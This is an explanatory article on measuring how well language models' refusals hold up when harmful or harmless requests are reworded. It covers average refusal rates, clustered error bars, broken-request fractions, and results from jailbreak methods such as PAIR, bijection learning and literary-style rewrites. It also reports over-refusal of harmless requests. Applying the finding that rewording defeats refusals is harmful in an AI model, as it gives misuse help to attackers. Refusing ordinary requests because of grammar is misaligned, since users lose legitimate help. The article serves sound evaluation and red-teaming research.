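# Reporting how well a model's refusals hold up under rewording: averages, worst cases, spread and attempt curves

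## What a refusal robustness figure summarises

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. But a model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another that asks for the same thing. Evaluators therefore test each request in many wordings and condense the results into a figure: an average refusal rate, a count of the requests the model answers in at least one wording, a score for how much the answers vary, or a curve of failures against the number of tries. These figures come from the same kind of data but can rank the same models differently.

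A request is what a user asks for, regardless of wording. A rewording, or paraphrase, is a different text that makes the same request, and a request's paraphrase set is all the rewordings that an evaluation tests. Compliance is an answer that gives the requested help.

Wording can greatly affect how often a model refuses even harmless requests. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested several paraphrases of questions about local hospitals, doctors, nursing homes, restaurants and advisory firms. The paraphrase that asked for a list was never refused in any of the five fields. Two others, which asked for advice or about trust, were refused 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes.

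### The outcome table

The raw data form a table with one row per request and one column per rewording. Each cell holds one or more answers sampled from the model, and a judge labels every answer as refusal or compliance. The judge may be a person, a written rule or another model.

Number the requests i = 1, …, n and the rewordings j = 1, …, m. The central quantity is p_ij, the probability that request i in wording j obtains compliance when the model answers once. Nobody observes p_ij directly. The evaluator sees labels: y_ijr equals 1 if the judge labels the r-th answer in the cell as compliance, and 0 if the judge labels it a refusal. With R answers in the cell, the estimate of p_ij is the share of ones:

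p̂_ij = (y_ij1 + y_ij2 + … + y_ijR) / R

With a single answer per cell, this estimate can only be 0 or 1. If the true p_ij is 0.2, one answer will be a refusal 80% of the time, and even ten answers will all be refusals about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

In some evaluations, column j is a style, such as a question or a command, that the evaluator applies to every request, so it makes sense to compare columns. In others, each request has its own unrelated set of paraphrases, and the column number is only a label.

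A table also describes only one configuration of one system. Changing the temperature, the length limit, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the earlier messages in the conversation can change every p_ij in it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, studied whether a model that has just refused a large request becomes more willing to grant a smaller one. As a control, nine commercial models answered one harmless question before the real one, which asked for a critical opinion about a class of institutions. Compliance with the real question fell on all nine, by 17.8 percentage points overall, even though its wording was unchanged.

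### Why one wording can draw different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely tokens. p_ij is a probability because an early pick can affect whether the model refuses or complies, so the same wording can produce either result on different runs.

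Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token, the same prompt may not give the same answer every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that providers process many users' prompts together in batches, and that a different batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order slightly alters the scores. When two tokens score almost the same, that small difference can change which one scores higher, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

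Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this randomness changes whether a model refuses. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures from 0 to 1, and had a judge label each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts received more than one label. At temperature zero the share was still 5–12%, partly because the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts. All four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

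Jordan took prompts outside the harmful set that six commercial models had refused once, and sent each prompt four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and 15.0% (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the prompts then drew a mixture of refusals and other answers. Two judges labelled every answer, and the shares depend on how their disagreements are handled. Under other defensible rules, the GPT-5.6 Sol share ran from 1.1% to 29.1%. Randomness within a cell clearly exists, so an evaluator needs several answers per cell to separate it from the effect of wording.

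### Threat models, and harmless requests

A threat model describes who is trying to obtain harmful help, their skill and access, and how many tries they get. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalises this in three parts: the criteria for a successful answer, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. In the outcome table, the criteria determine how the judge should label the cells, the goals determine which requests belong in the rows, and the conditions determine which rewordings are realistic and how many answers the attacker may collect.

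*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. This person will not stop at the first refusal, so a table with one plain wording per request would reveal little about the risk they pose. A different table, with common phrasings in the columns, is needed for a curious user who types one question and moves on.

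The requests need checking too, because compliance is a failure only when the request is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed part of a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier evaluation. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering only one would clearly break the provider's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Answering those two is not a failure, even if the evaluation scores it as one.

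The same table works for harmless requests, but the failure is now a refusal, which researchers call over-refusal. The chance of failure in a cell is p_ij for a harmful request and 1 − p_ij for a harmless one. Harmless requests involve no attacker, so the evaluator instead describes how ordinary users tend to phrase their requests and whether they would ask again.

Reporting refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests helps prevent a misreading of either. *Mood Matters* (2026) compared grammatical forms and found that the model refused harmful requests most often when they were phrased as commands (100%) or statements (98%). It also refused harmless requests most often in these forms (25% and 30%). At least part of the model's reaction therefore seems to be to the grammar, regardless of content, so the high refusal rates on harmful requests do not by themselves show that the model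 recognises harm best in these forms.

### What counts as a refusal

Many answers fall between a flat refusal and full help. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify answers as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance based on what they deliver, so an answer that announces a refusal and then gives the help counts as compliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) likewise labels a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as compliance, and a vague deflection with no substance as a refusal.

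Evaluators disagree about other cases, such as when a model declines a request but offers general advice on the subject. Under the judge instructions in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), such an answer counts as "not refused" if the advice addresses the request. Under Jordan's instructions, it counts as a refusal if the model offers a different task, and as partial help if the model gives a watered-down version of the original one. The rules differ because the first judge was used to filter out models that would not engage with an experiment, while Jordan's was used to measure compliance. A reader who sees only "refusal rate" cannot tell which rule produced it.

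A binary table of refusals and compliances needs a rule for classifying partial answers. In Larsen's data, 17.8% of prompts received both labels across the 20 answers when he counted partial help as compliance, compared with 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

A refusal may also come from a filter rather than the model. Jordan separates three layers: a provider's filter that stops the prompt before or during generation, the model's own refusal, and a filter that checks the output afterwards. He sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The provider's input filter stopped 794 of them and the model refused 790, so about half of the recorded refusals came from the filter. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, the filter blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so the filter accounted for 73.7% of refusals.

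How a report counts filtered prompts can change how models compare. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 32.8% of prompts with no input filter. Opus 5 looks somewhat less prone to over-refusal than Haiku if filtered prompts count as refusals (23.6%), and far less prone if only written refusals count (6.2%). On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, leaving out the filter makes Opus 5 look worse. Its written refusals covered 59.7% of prompts, against 98.4% for Haiku, but the filter blocked a further 34.6%. Filtered prompts should count as refusals in a measure of what a user of the product can obtain, but a measure of what the model has learned to refuse should leave them out of the calculation altogether, since nobody knows how the model would have answered them.

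Evaluators can easily miss this distinction in their own logs. According to *Refusals and fallback*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a filtered request returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", not an error. A filter can also cut an answer off midway, leaving a fragment of text, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes. A program that reads only the text may misclassify both. In an extreme case from *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions inside stories, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered, but counting the blocked attempts as wrong answers would have given it an average score near zero.

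The simplest judge is a program that searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Jordan compared this method with the labels of two judge models and found that it overcounted refusals for some models and undercounted them for others. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the phrase search gave a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judge models gave 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judge models gave 11.5%, because Opus 5 phrased its refusals conversationally. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was therefore more than four times that of Opus 5 according to the phrase search, but less than twice according to the judge models.

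Comparisons with human labels confirm the weakness. The phrase search in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) matched the majority label of three human readers on 80.0% of 200 answers and overcounted refusals. In a smaller test of 50 answers in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), phrase search caught only 36% of the real refusals, while a model trained to detect unsafe content caught 84%.

Judge models do better but still make mistakes. Li and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 95 of 100 answers. Jordan's two judges, where they agreed with each other, matched a human reader on 81 of 89, and in seven of the eight mismatches they saw a refusal where the human saw compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors enter a success rate. Let TPR be the share of real compliance that the judge detects, and FPR the share of real refusals that it mistakes for compliance. The probability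 that a single answer goes into the table as a 1 is then

TPR × p_ij + FPR × (1 − p_ij)

With a false positive rate of 5%, a wording that never works still appears to succeed in one answer out of twenty. The problem worsens when an evaluation tries many times and looks for a single success.

### Three example models

Three invented models, A, B and C, illustrate how much the pattern in such a table can vary. Each receives the same 10 harmful requests in the same 10 styles of rewording, and the evaluator samples one answer per cell. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the judge makes no errors and each model always gives the same answer to the same wording, so every p_ij is 0 or 1. In the tables, 1 marks compliance and a dot marks a refusal (0).

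Model A complies with request i only when it is worded in style i, so exactly one style works for each request, and that style is different for every request.

| Model A: request | Style 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 2 | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 3 | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
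| 4 | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 5 | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · | · |
| 6 | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · | · |
| 7 | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · | · |
| 8 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · | · |
| 9 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 | · |
| 10 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | 1 |

Model B complies with request 1 in all ten wordings and refuses everything else.

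| Model B: request | Style 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 3 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 4 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 5 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 6 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 7 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
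| 8 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 9 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 10 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |

Model C has the same kind of gap as model B, but for two requests.

| Model C: request | Style 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
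| 3 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 4 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 5 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 6 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 7 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 8 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 9 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 10 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |

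## Averaging refusal over rewordings

The mean refusal rate is the share of tested wordings that a model refuses, averaged over requests. For harmful requests, evaluators often report average compliance instead and call it the attack success rate (ASR). ASR can also mean a share of requests, but here it means a share of attempts.

To calculate the average, an evaluator first decides whose wordings it should represent. Each wording gets a weight q_ij, the proportion of the time that those people would phrase request i in wording j, and the weights for one request add up to 1. Each request then gets a weight w_i, and these add up to 1 across all requests. Average compliance is

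Σ_i w_i × (Σ_j q_ij × p̂_ij)

where Σ means "add up over". The mean refusal rate is 1 minus this number. If all requests and all wordings count equally, average compliance in a table with one answer per cell is simply the number of ones divided by the number of cells. Models A and B each have 10 ones in 100 cells, so their average compliance is 10% and their mean refusal rate is 90%. Model C has 20 ones, which gives 20% and 80%.

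### Which wordings the average represents

The average for the same model can change a lot with the choice of wordings. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, the overall refusal rate for questions about nursing homes was 40%. Three of the paraphrases never drew a refusal in any field, so an evaluator who had used only those three would have reported 0%.

The choice of wording can also affect one model more than another. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on legitimate criminal-law requests that began with a claim of authority, such as the user being a lawyer. Rewording the lawyer claim barely changed how many requests Llama refused (11 and 12 out of 200), but raised Apertus's refusals from 34 to 57. Apertus therefore refused about three times as often as Llama with one wording and about five times as often with the other.

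Before averaging, the evaluator has to check that every wording makes the same request. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) edited requests for help with research misconduct and sent the original and edited versions to eight models. Turning a request to do something into a question about whether it would be acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88%. But someone asking whether an act is acceptable wants a different kind of answer from someone asking for help with it, so the two versions do not belong in the same paraphrase set.

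Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a stricter procedure for factual and mathematical questions. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, used a model to check whether the rest asked for exactly the same information, and used a second model to check that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human readers agreed with the result for 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset.

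Chat logs can show which wordings people use. *RAW* (2026) matched similar prompts from such logs, and in one group of 739 pairs, 455 were almost word-for-word repeats. One user sent the same yes-or-no prompt twice in a month, and the model refused it once and answered it once. To represent users who repeat a prompt like this, an evaluator should sample more answers to the same wording, and a wide range of styles would add little. But *RAW* selected the pairs for their similarity, so they do not show how often people rephrase a request more freely.

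Without such data, evaluators usually give every variant the same weight. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for tasks that involve several documents, builds its test sets by choosing prompt variants uniformly at random. Equal weighting is simple and easy to reproduce, but the average then represents the evaluator's own list of variants, which may not resemble what users type.

### Plain prompts and stylistic rewrites

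In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of how wording can affect an average. They took harmful prompts from AILuminate, a public test of model safety by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had a language model rewrite them in five literary and scholarly styles. They tested 31 models from several developers, allowing one attempt per prompt and no follow-up messages. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was safe, and people reviewed the uncertain cases.

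Average compliance was 3.84% for the original prompts. For the rewritten ones, the paper reports 55.75% in the abstract, where it is called the overall rate, and 55.14% in the results. The 55.75% figure matches the simple average of the 31 models' rates on rewritten prompts. It cannot include the original prompts, because they would pull it below 55.14%. The 55.14% figure probably comes from pooling all the answers, which gives less weight to models with fewer labelled answers. With either figure, the gap between original and rewritten prompts is more than 51 percentage points.

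Both 3.84% and 55% are valid averages, but for different groups of users. If nine out of ten users wrote plainly and the tenth used one of these styles, average compliance would be about 9%. With an even split, it would be about 29%. Compliance also ranges from 36.83% to 64.68% across the five styles, so another set of five could have produced a noticeably different average.

There are two reasons for caution about the size of the gap. The rewritten prompts came with extra task instructions, so the results do not separate the effect of the style from the effect of the added task. The judges were also told to label an answer unsafe when uncertain. This can have had only a small effect on the plain prompts, where they labelled less than 4% of answers unsafe in total, but the rewritten prompts may have produced more ambiguous answers. Neither problem seems likely to explain the whole gap, since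 the same prompts and judges produced rates from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

### How much each request counts

Equal weights suit an evaluator who wants to know how well a model handles a list of harms. An evaluator who wants to predict how many incoming harmful requests the model will comply with should weight each request by how often people make it. Suppose request 1 makes up half of all harmful traffic. Model B always complies with this request and refuses the others, so its average compliance rises from 10% to 50%. Model A complies with one in ten wordings of every request, so its average stays at 10%.

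How prompts are weighted can change the ranking of real models too. Across all the rewritten prompts in Galisai and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B complied less often than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5% against 73.2%). On prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it complied more often (76.7% against 61.4%). An evaluator who weights all the prompts equally would prefer GPT-OSS, while one who gives most of the weight to the weapons prompts would prefer Gemini.

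*PowerBench* (2026) measures how models respond to requests that would shift power from one party to another. It weights each of its 24 models by the model's share of requests on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. An evaluator with logs of how often each request arrives can weight requests in the same way.

### Error bars

An evaluator tests only a sample of the requests that people could make, and a different sample would give a slightly different average. An error bar shows how large this difference is likely to be. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating error bars, notes that published evaluations have mostly left them out.

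Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard method. If N independent tests each end in success or failure, and a share p are successes, the standard error of p is

√(p × (1 − p) / N)

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the average to 1.96 above it. With 100 requests, 10 rewordings of each and 10% compliance, N seems to be 1,000, which gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points.

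This is too small, because the 1,000 cells are not independent. If a model refuses one wording of a request, it will probably refuse many of the others. Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster, and they measure the similarity within clusters with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines it as

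ρ = b / (b + w)

where b is the variance between clusters and w is the variance within them. At ρ = 0, knowing how the model answered one wording tells the evaluator nothing about the others. At ρ = 1, all wordings of a request give the same result. In that case, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes, there is no benefit in measuring more than one member of each cluster.

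The effect on the error bar follows from the variance of a sum. Let each result have variance v, and let each request have m rewordings. The sum of the m results has variance mv from the individual results, plus m(m − 1)ρv from the correlations between pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the request's average:

(v / m) × (1 + ρ(m − 1))

If the results were independent, the variance would be v / m. The extra factor, 1 + ρ(m − 1), is the design effect. Dividing the number of cells by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative.

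If ρ is 0.5 in the example with 100 requests, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The 1,000 cells carry as much information as about 182 independent tests, so the standard error is 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.6% to 14.4%, while the calculation that ignored the correlation gave 8.1% to 11.9%.

The same formula shows whether to add more rewordings or more requests. In this table, average compliance is 10% and ρ is 0.5 throughout.

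| Requests | Rewordings of each | Cells | Design effect | Effective sample | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 182 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 50.5 | 198 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 5.5 | 364 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 |

Using ten times as many rewordings hardly makes the average more precise, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of requests divided by ρ, which is 200 here. Adding requests helps much more. An evaluator who wants only a precise average is therefore better off testing many requests in a few wordings each, although this reveals less about how consistently the model refuses each request when it is reworded.

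A correlation of 0.5 is high compared with other fields. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. But answers to one request may well be more alike than students in one seminar group. Miller reports that allowing for clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. This implies a ρ of about 0.28. With that value, the standard error in the example would be 1.8 points, still almost double the figure that ignores the correlation.

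An evaluator can calculate the standard error of the average without guessing ρ. If every request has the same number of rewordings and the same weight, the standard error is the standard deviation of the outcome table's row averages divided by the square root of the number of requests. Alternatively, the evaluator can use the bootstrap, which draws requests at random from the table many times, recalculates the average each time, and measures how much it varies. Each draw must include all of a request's rewordings, or the bootstrap will also treat the cells as independent.

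The formula for independent tests gives models A and B the same standard error, 3 points. Calculated from the row averages, the standard error is 0 for model A, because every row averages 10%, and 10 points for model B, which has one row at 100% and nine at 0%. If the evaluator had left out request 1, model B would have appeared to refuse everything. Neither error bar is reliable with only ten requests, but model B's average depends much more on which requests the evaluator picked.

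Small samples are a wider problem because the 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points, and an effective sample of 182 is close to that limit at best. The problem is worst when failures are rare. With 1% compliance instead of 10% in the same example, the interval would run from −0.4% to 2.4%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. Intervals designed for proportions, such as the Wilson interval, avoid negative bounds.

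When two models answer the same requests, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each request and putting the error bar on the average difference. Some requests are harder for both models to refuse, and taking differences removes much of this shared variation. In his example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the variance by a third.

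None of these error bars accounts for the choice of wordings. An evaluator could test thousands of requests in plain language and get a very narrow interval around 4%, but that interval would not apply to the literary styles that raised average compliance above 50%.

### Mizrahi and colleagues' case for several wordings

The argument for testing several wordings comes from research on models' skills. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) observed that benchmarks such as BIG-bench gave every model a single instruction for each task. They generated about 5,000 paraphrases of these instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, which included word puzzles and logic problems but not refusals. Small changes in wording had large effects. For example, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average score of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL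 by 46.

The models' ranking also changed. In 15 of the 25 tasks with automatically generated paraphrases, some pairs of paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings. In one task, the model T0pp came first with one instruction and ninth with another.

Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that the right summary depends on who will use it, and they proposed three:

- **Maximum performance (MaxP)** is the score with the best single instruction. It suits a developer who builds an application around one fixed instruction and can choose the best one.
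- **Average performance (AvgP)** is the mean score over all instructions. The researchers recommend it to developers who present a new model.
- **The combined performance score (CPS)** is MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP)). It suits products such as chatbots, which should perform well and also cope with varied instructions.

In a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, so its combined score was 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. The model would be fairly capable for a developer who found the best instruction, but people who wrote their own would usually get much worse results.

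For refusals, the equivalent of MaxP is the highest compliance rate in any column of the outcome table. This is 10% for both models, because MaxP uses the same instruction for every item. An attacker can choose a different wording for each request, and would get help with all ten requests from model A but only one from model B.

Later researchers reduced the number of tests the method needs and questioned some of the findings. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) aimed to estimate the full distribution of scores over instructions, including its quantiles, from less than 5% of the possible tests. An evaluator could then report, for example, the score a model reaches with the worst tenth of instructions.

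In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the variation came from the scoring. Rigid methods, such as the exact text matching that Mizrahi and colleagues used for the BIG-bench tasks, can mark a correct answer as wrong because of its format. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 instruction templates. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with a rigid method but only 0.005 with a judge model. Refusal tests that search for fixed phrases have a similar weakness.

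Even so, when human readers checked the answers to a sample of questions from six benchmarks, correctness changed with at least one template for 27% of the questions. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with 13 models. Paraphrasing typically changed overall accuracy by 0–5 percentage points, but in some tests the most common answer across paraphrases differed from the answer to the original for more than a fifth of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, about 31% of GPT-3.5's paraphrase sets received more than one label, but its accuracy fell only from 52.3% to 51.0% because gains on some questions largely cancelled out losses on others.

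The average for factual questions seems fairly stable under ordinary paraphrasing, at least with a good judge. Refusals may be less stable. The nursing home questions and the literary rewrites both produced large shifts, although their wordings differed more than ordinary paraphrases do.

### What the average predicts

The average gives the expected number of failures per request. If people send 1,000 harmful requests whose wordings match the evaluator's weights, models A and B will each comply with about 100, and model C with about 200. Correlation between rewordings makes this prediction less certain but does not change the expected number. The average is therefore useful for estimating failures among people who ask once, and it can be scaled up to a whole product's traffic.

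The average doesn't show where the failures are. Model B's developer could fix all its failures by closing one gap, while model A's developer would have to fix ten combinations of request and style. Model C has the worst average of the three, but it never helps with eight of the ten requests in any tested wording, while model A can be made to help with all ten.

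## Counting requests that any rewording breaks

Someone who keeps rephrasing a harmful request needs only one wording that works. The broken-request fraction is the share of requests for which at least one tested rewording gets the model to comply.

With one answer per cell, the evaluator takes the largest entry in each row of the outcome table and averages these over the requests:

(1 / n) × Σ_i max_j y_ij

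Here max_j y_ij is 1 if any rewording of request i gets the model to comply, and 0 if the model refuses them all. If a cell holds several answers, one compliant answer breaks the request, so each extra answer works like an extra attempt.

Every row of model A's table contains a 1, so its broken-request fraction is 100%. Model B's is 10% and model C's is 20%. Model C had the highest average compliance, but model A is by far the worst by this count.

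The error bar is simpler to calculate than the one for the average. Each request gives a single result, so similarity between its rewordings no longer matters, and the formula for independent tests applies with N equal to the number of requests. As before, the error bar covers only uncertainty from the choice of requests, not the choice of rewordings.

### Worst style and worst rewording

Evaluators use the term "worst case" for two different quantities. One is the compliance rate of the single most successful style, which corresponds to Mizrahi and colleagues' MaxP:

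max_j ( (1 / n) × Σ_i y_ij )

The other is the broken-request fraction, which allows a different style for each request.

| Model | Average compliance | Worst single style | Broken-request fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The two formulas use the same operations in a different order. Averaging first hides model A's weakness, and taking the maximum first reveals it.

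The broken-request fraction is at least as high as the worst single style's success rate, since it includes every request that style breaks, and no higher than the sum of the column averages. Models B and C are at the lower limit because all their styles break the same requests. Model A is at the upper limit because no two of its styles break the same request. If a paper reports only that each of ten styles had a 10% success rate, the broken-request fraction could be anything from 10% to 100%.

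When the column numbers are only labels, the worst single style has no meaning, but the evaluator can still calculate the broken-request fraction.

### Growth with the number of rewordings

A request counts as broken once any rewording breaks it, so adding rewordings can't lower the broken-request fraction. For model A, each new style breaks one more request. With only one style tested, model A would have scored 10% and model C 20%. With two styles they would have tied, and from the third style on model A would have looked worse. A broken-request fraction should therefore be reported with the number of tries. A later section covers the full curve.

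An early study of answer quality shows the same kind of growth. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, built RobustAlpacaEval from a small set of ordinary user queries. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each query, making eleven wordings with the original, and people corrected the paraphrases for meaning and naturalness. The researchers tested seven models of the time, including ChatGPT and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2.

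RobustAlpacaEval measures answer quality, not refusals. A judge model estimated the probability that each answer was better than one from GPT-4 Turbo, so a score of 50 means equal quality. The worst score is the lowest of the eleven scores for each query, averaged over all queries. The worst wording can therefore differ from query to query, as it can in the broken-request fraction.

Llama-2-70B-chat had an average score of 29.18 and a worst score of 9.38. Cao and colleagues also calculated the worst score for smaller numbers of wordings, averaged over every possible selection:

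| Wordings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 29.18 | 21.01 | 17.48 | 13.95 | 11.19 | 9.38 |

The second wording lowered the score by about 8 points and the eleventh by only 0.55. The researchers concluded from this levelling off that ten paraphrases were enough. But the score was still falling, so 9.38 is the score for these eleven wordings, and more wordings could lower it further.

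The results suggest that evaluators would find it difficult to reduce testing to a short list of wordings that trouble every model. The same wording was the worst for all three Llama models on only 2% of queries, and for both Gemma models on 13%. If each model's worst wording were a random pick from the eleven, the figures would be about 0.8% and 9%, so the overlap was only slightly above chance. Across all seven models, it was close to zero. The models were also poor at predicting which of two wordings would get the better answer from them. If refusals follow the same pattern, an evaluator who tests one model only on the wordings that trouble another will miss many of the first model's weaknesses.

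### Union coverage and the Variant Sensitivity Measure

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) applies the same reasoning to harmful requests. Published attack methods usually have adjustable settings, but papers often report results for only one or a few configurations. The 2026 paper proposes two additional measures.

Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one tested configuration breaks. It is the broken-request fraction with configurations in the columns. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best configuration, from the attacker's point of view, with the average one:

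VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

Here ASR is the share of requests that one configuration breaks. A VSM of 0 means all configurations do equally well. A value near 1 means the best result is far above the typical one.

The researchers tested two methods, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 HarmBench requests. They used nine configurations of PAIR (three templates at three search depths) and 36 of bijection learning (six values for each of two settings). The table shows the results.

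| Method and model | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The union figures for PAIR combine the three templates at the greatest depth, so the union over all nine configurations could be higher. Even so, union coverage exceeds the best configuration by 18 to 33 percentage points in every row. For Llama-3.1-8B, 43 of the 100 requests broke in at least one configuration, though the 17% alone would make the model look fairly robust.

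VSM doesn't measure whether configurations break the same requests. Models A, B and C all have a VSM of 0 because all the columns in each table have the same average. VSM also depends heavily on which configurations the researcher includes. With bijection learning on Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 configurations broke no requests. If the researchers had tested only the six that share the most successful value of one setting, the best ASR would still have been 81%, but the VSM would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.19. Union coverage would have fallen less, from 100% to 95%.

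Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that the configurations are complementary, meaning that they succeed on different requests. But a gap between the best configuration and the union can also arise by chance. At the lowest depth, the three PAIR templates broke 19%, 17% and 24% of requests on Mistral-7B. If those successes fell on requests at random, the union would be

1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 ≈ 49%

The observed union was 48%. At the greatest depth, the same calculation gives 93%, and the observed union was 88%. The templates therefore overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or slightly more. Model A is an example of strong complementarity, because its union is 100% when chance would give only 65%. Since each PAIR configuration ran once per request, repeating the best template might also have broken many more requests. A test with such repeats would show how much the variety of templates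 adds.

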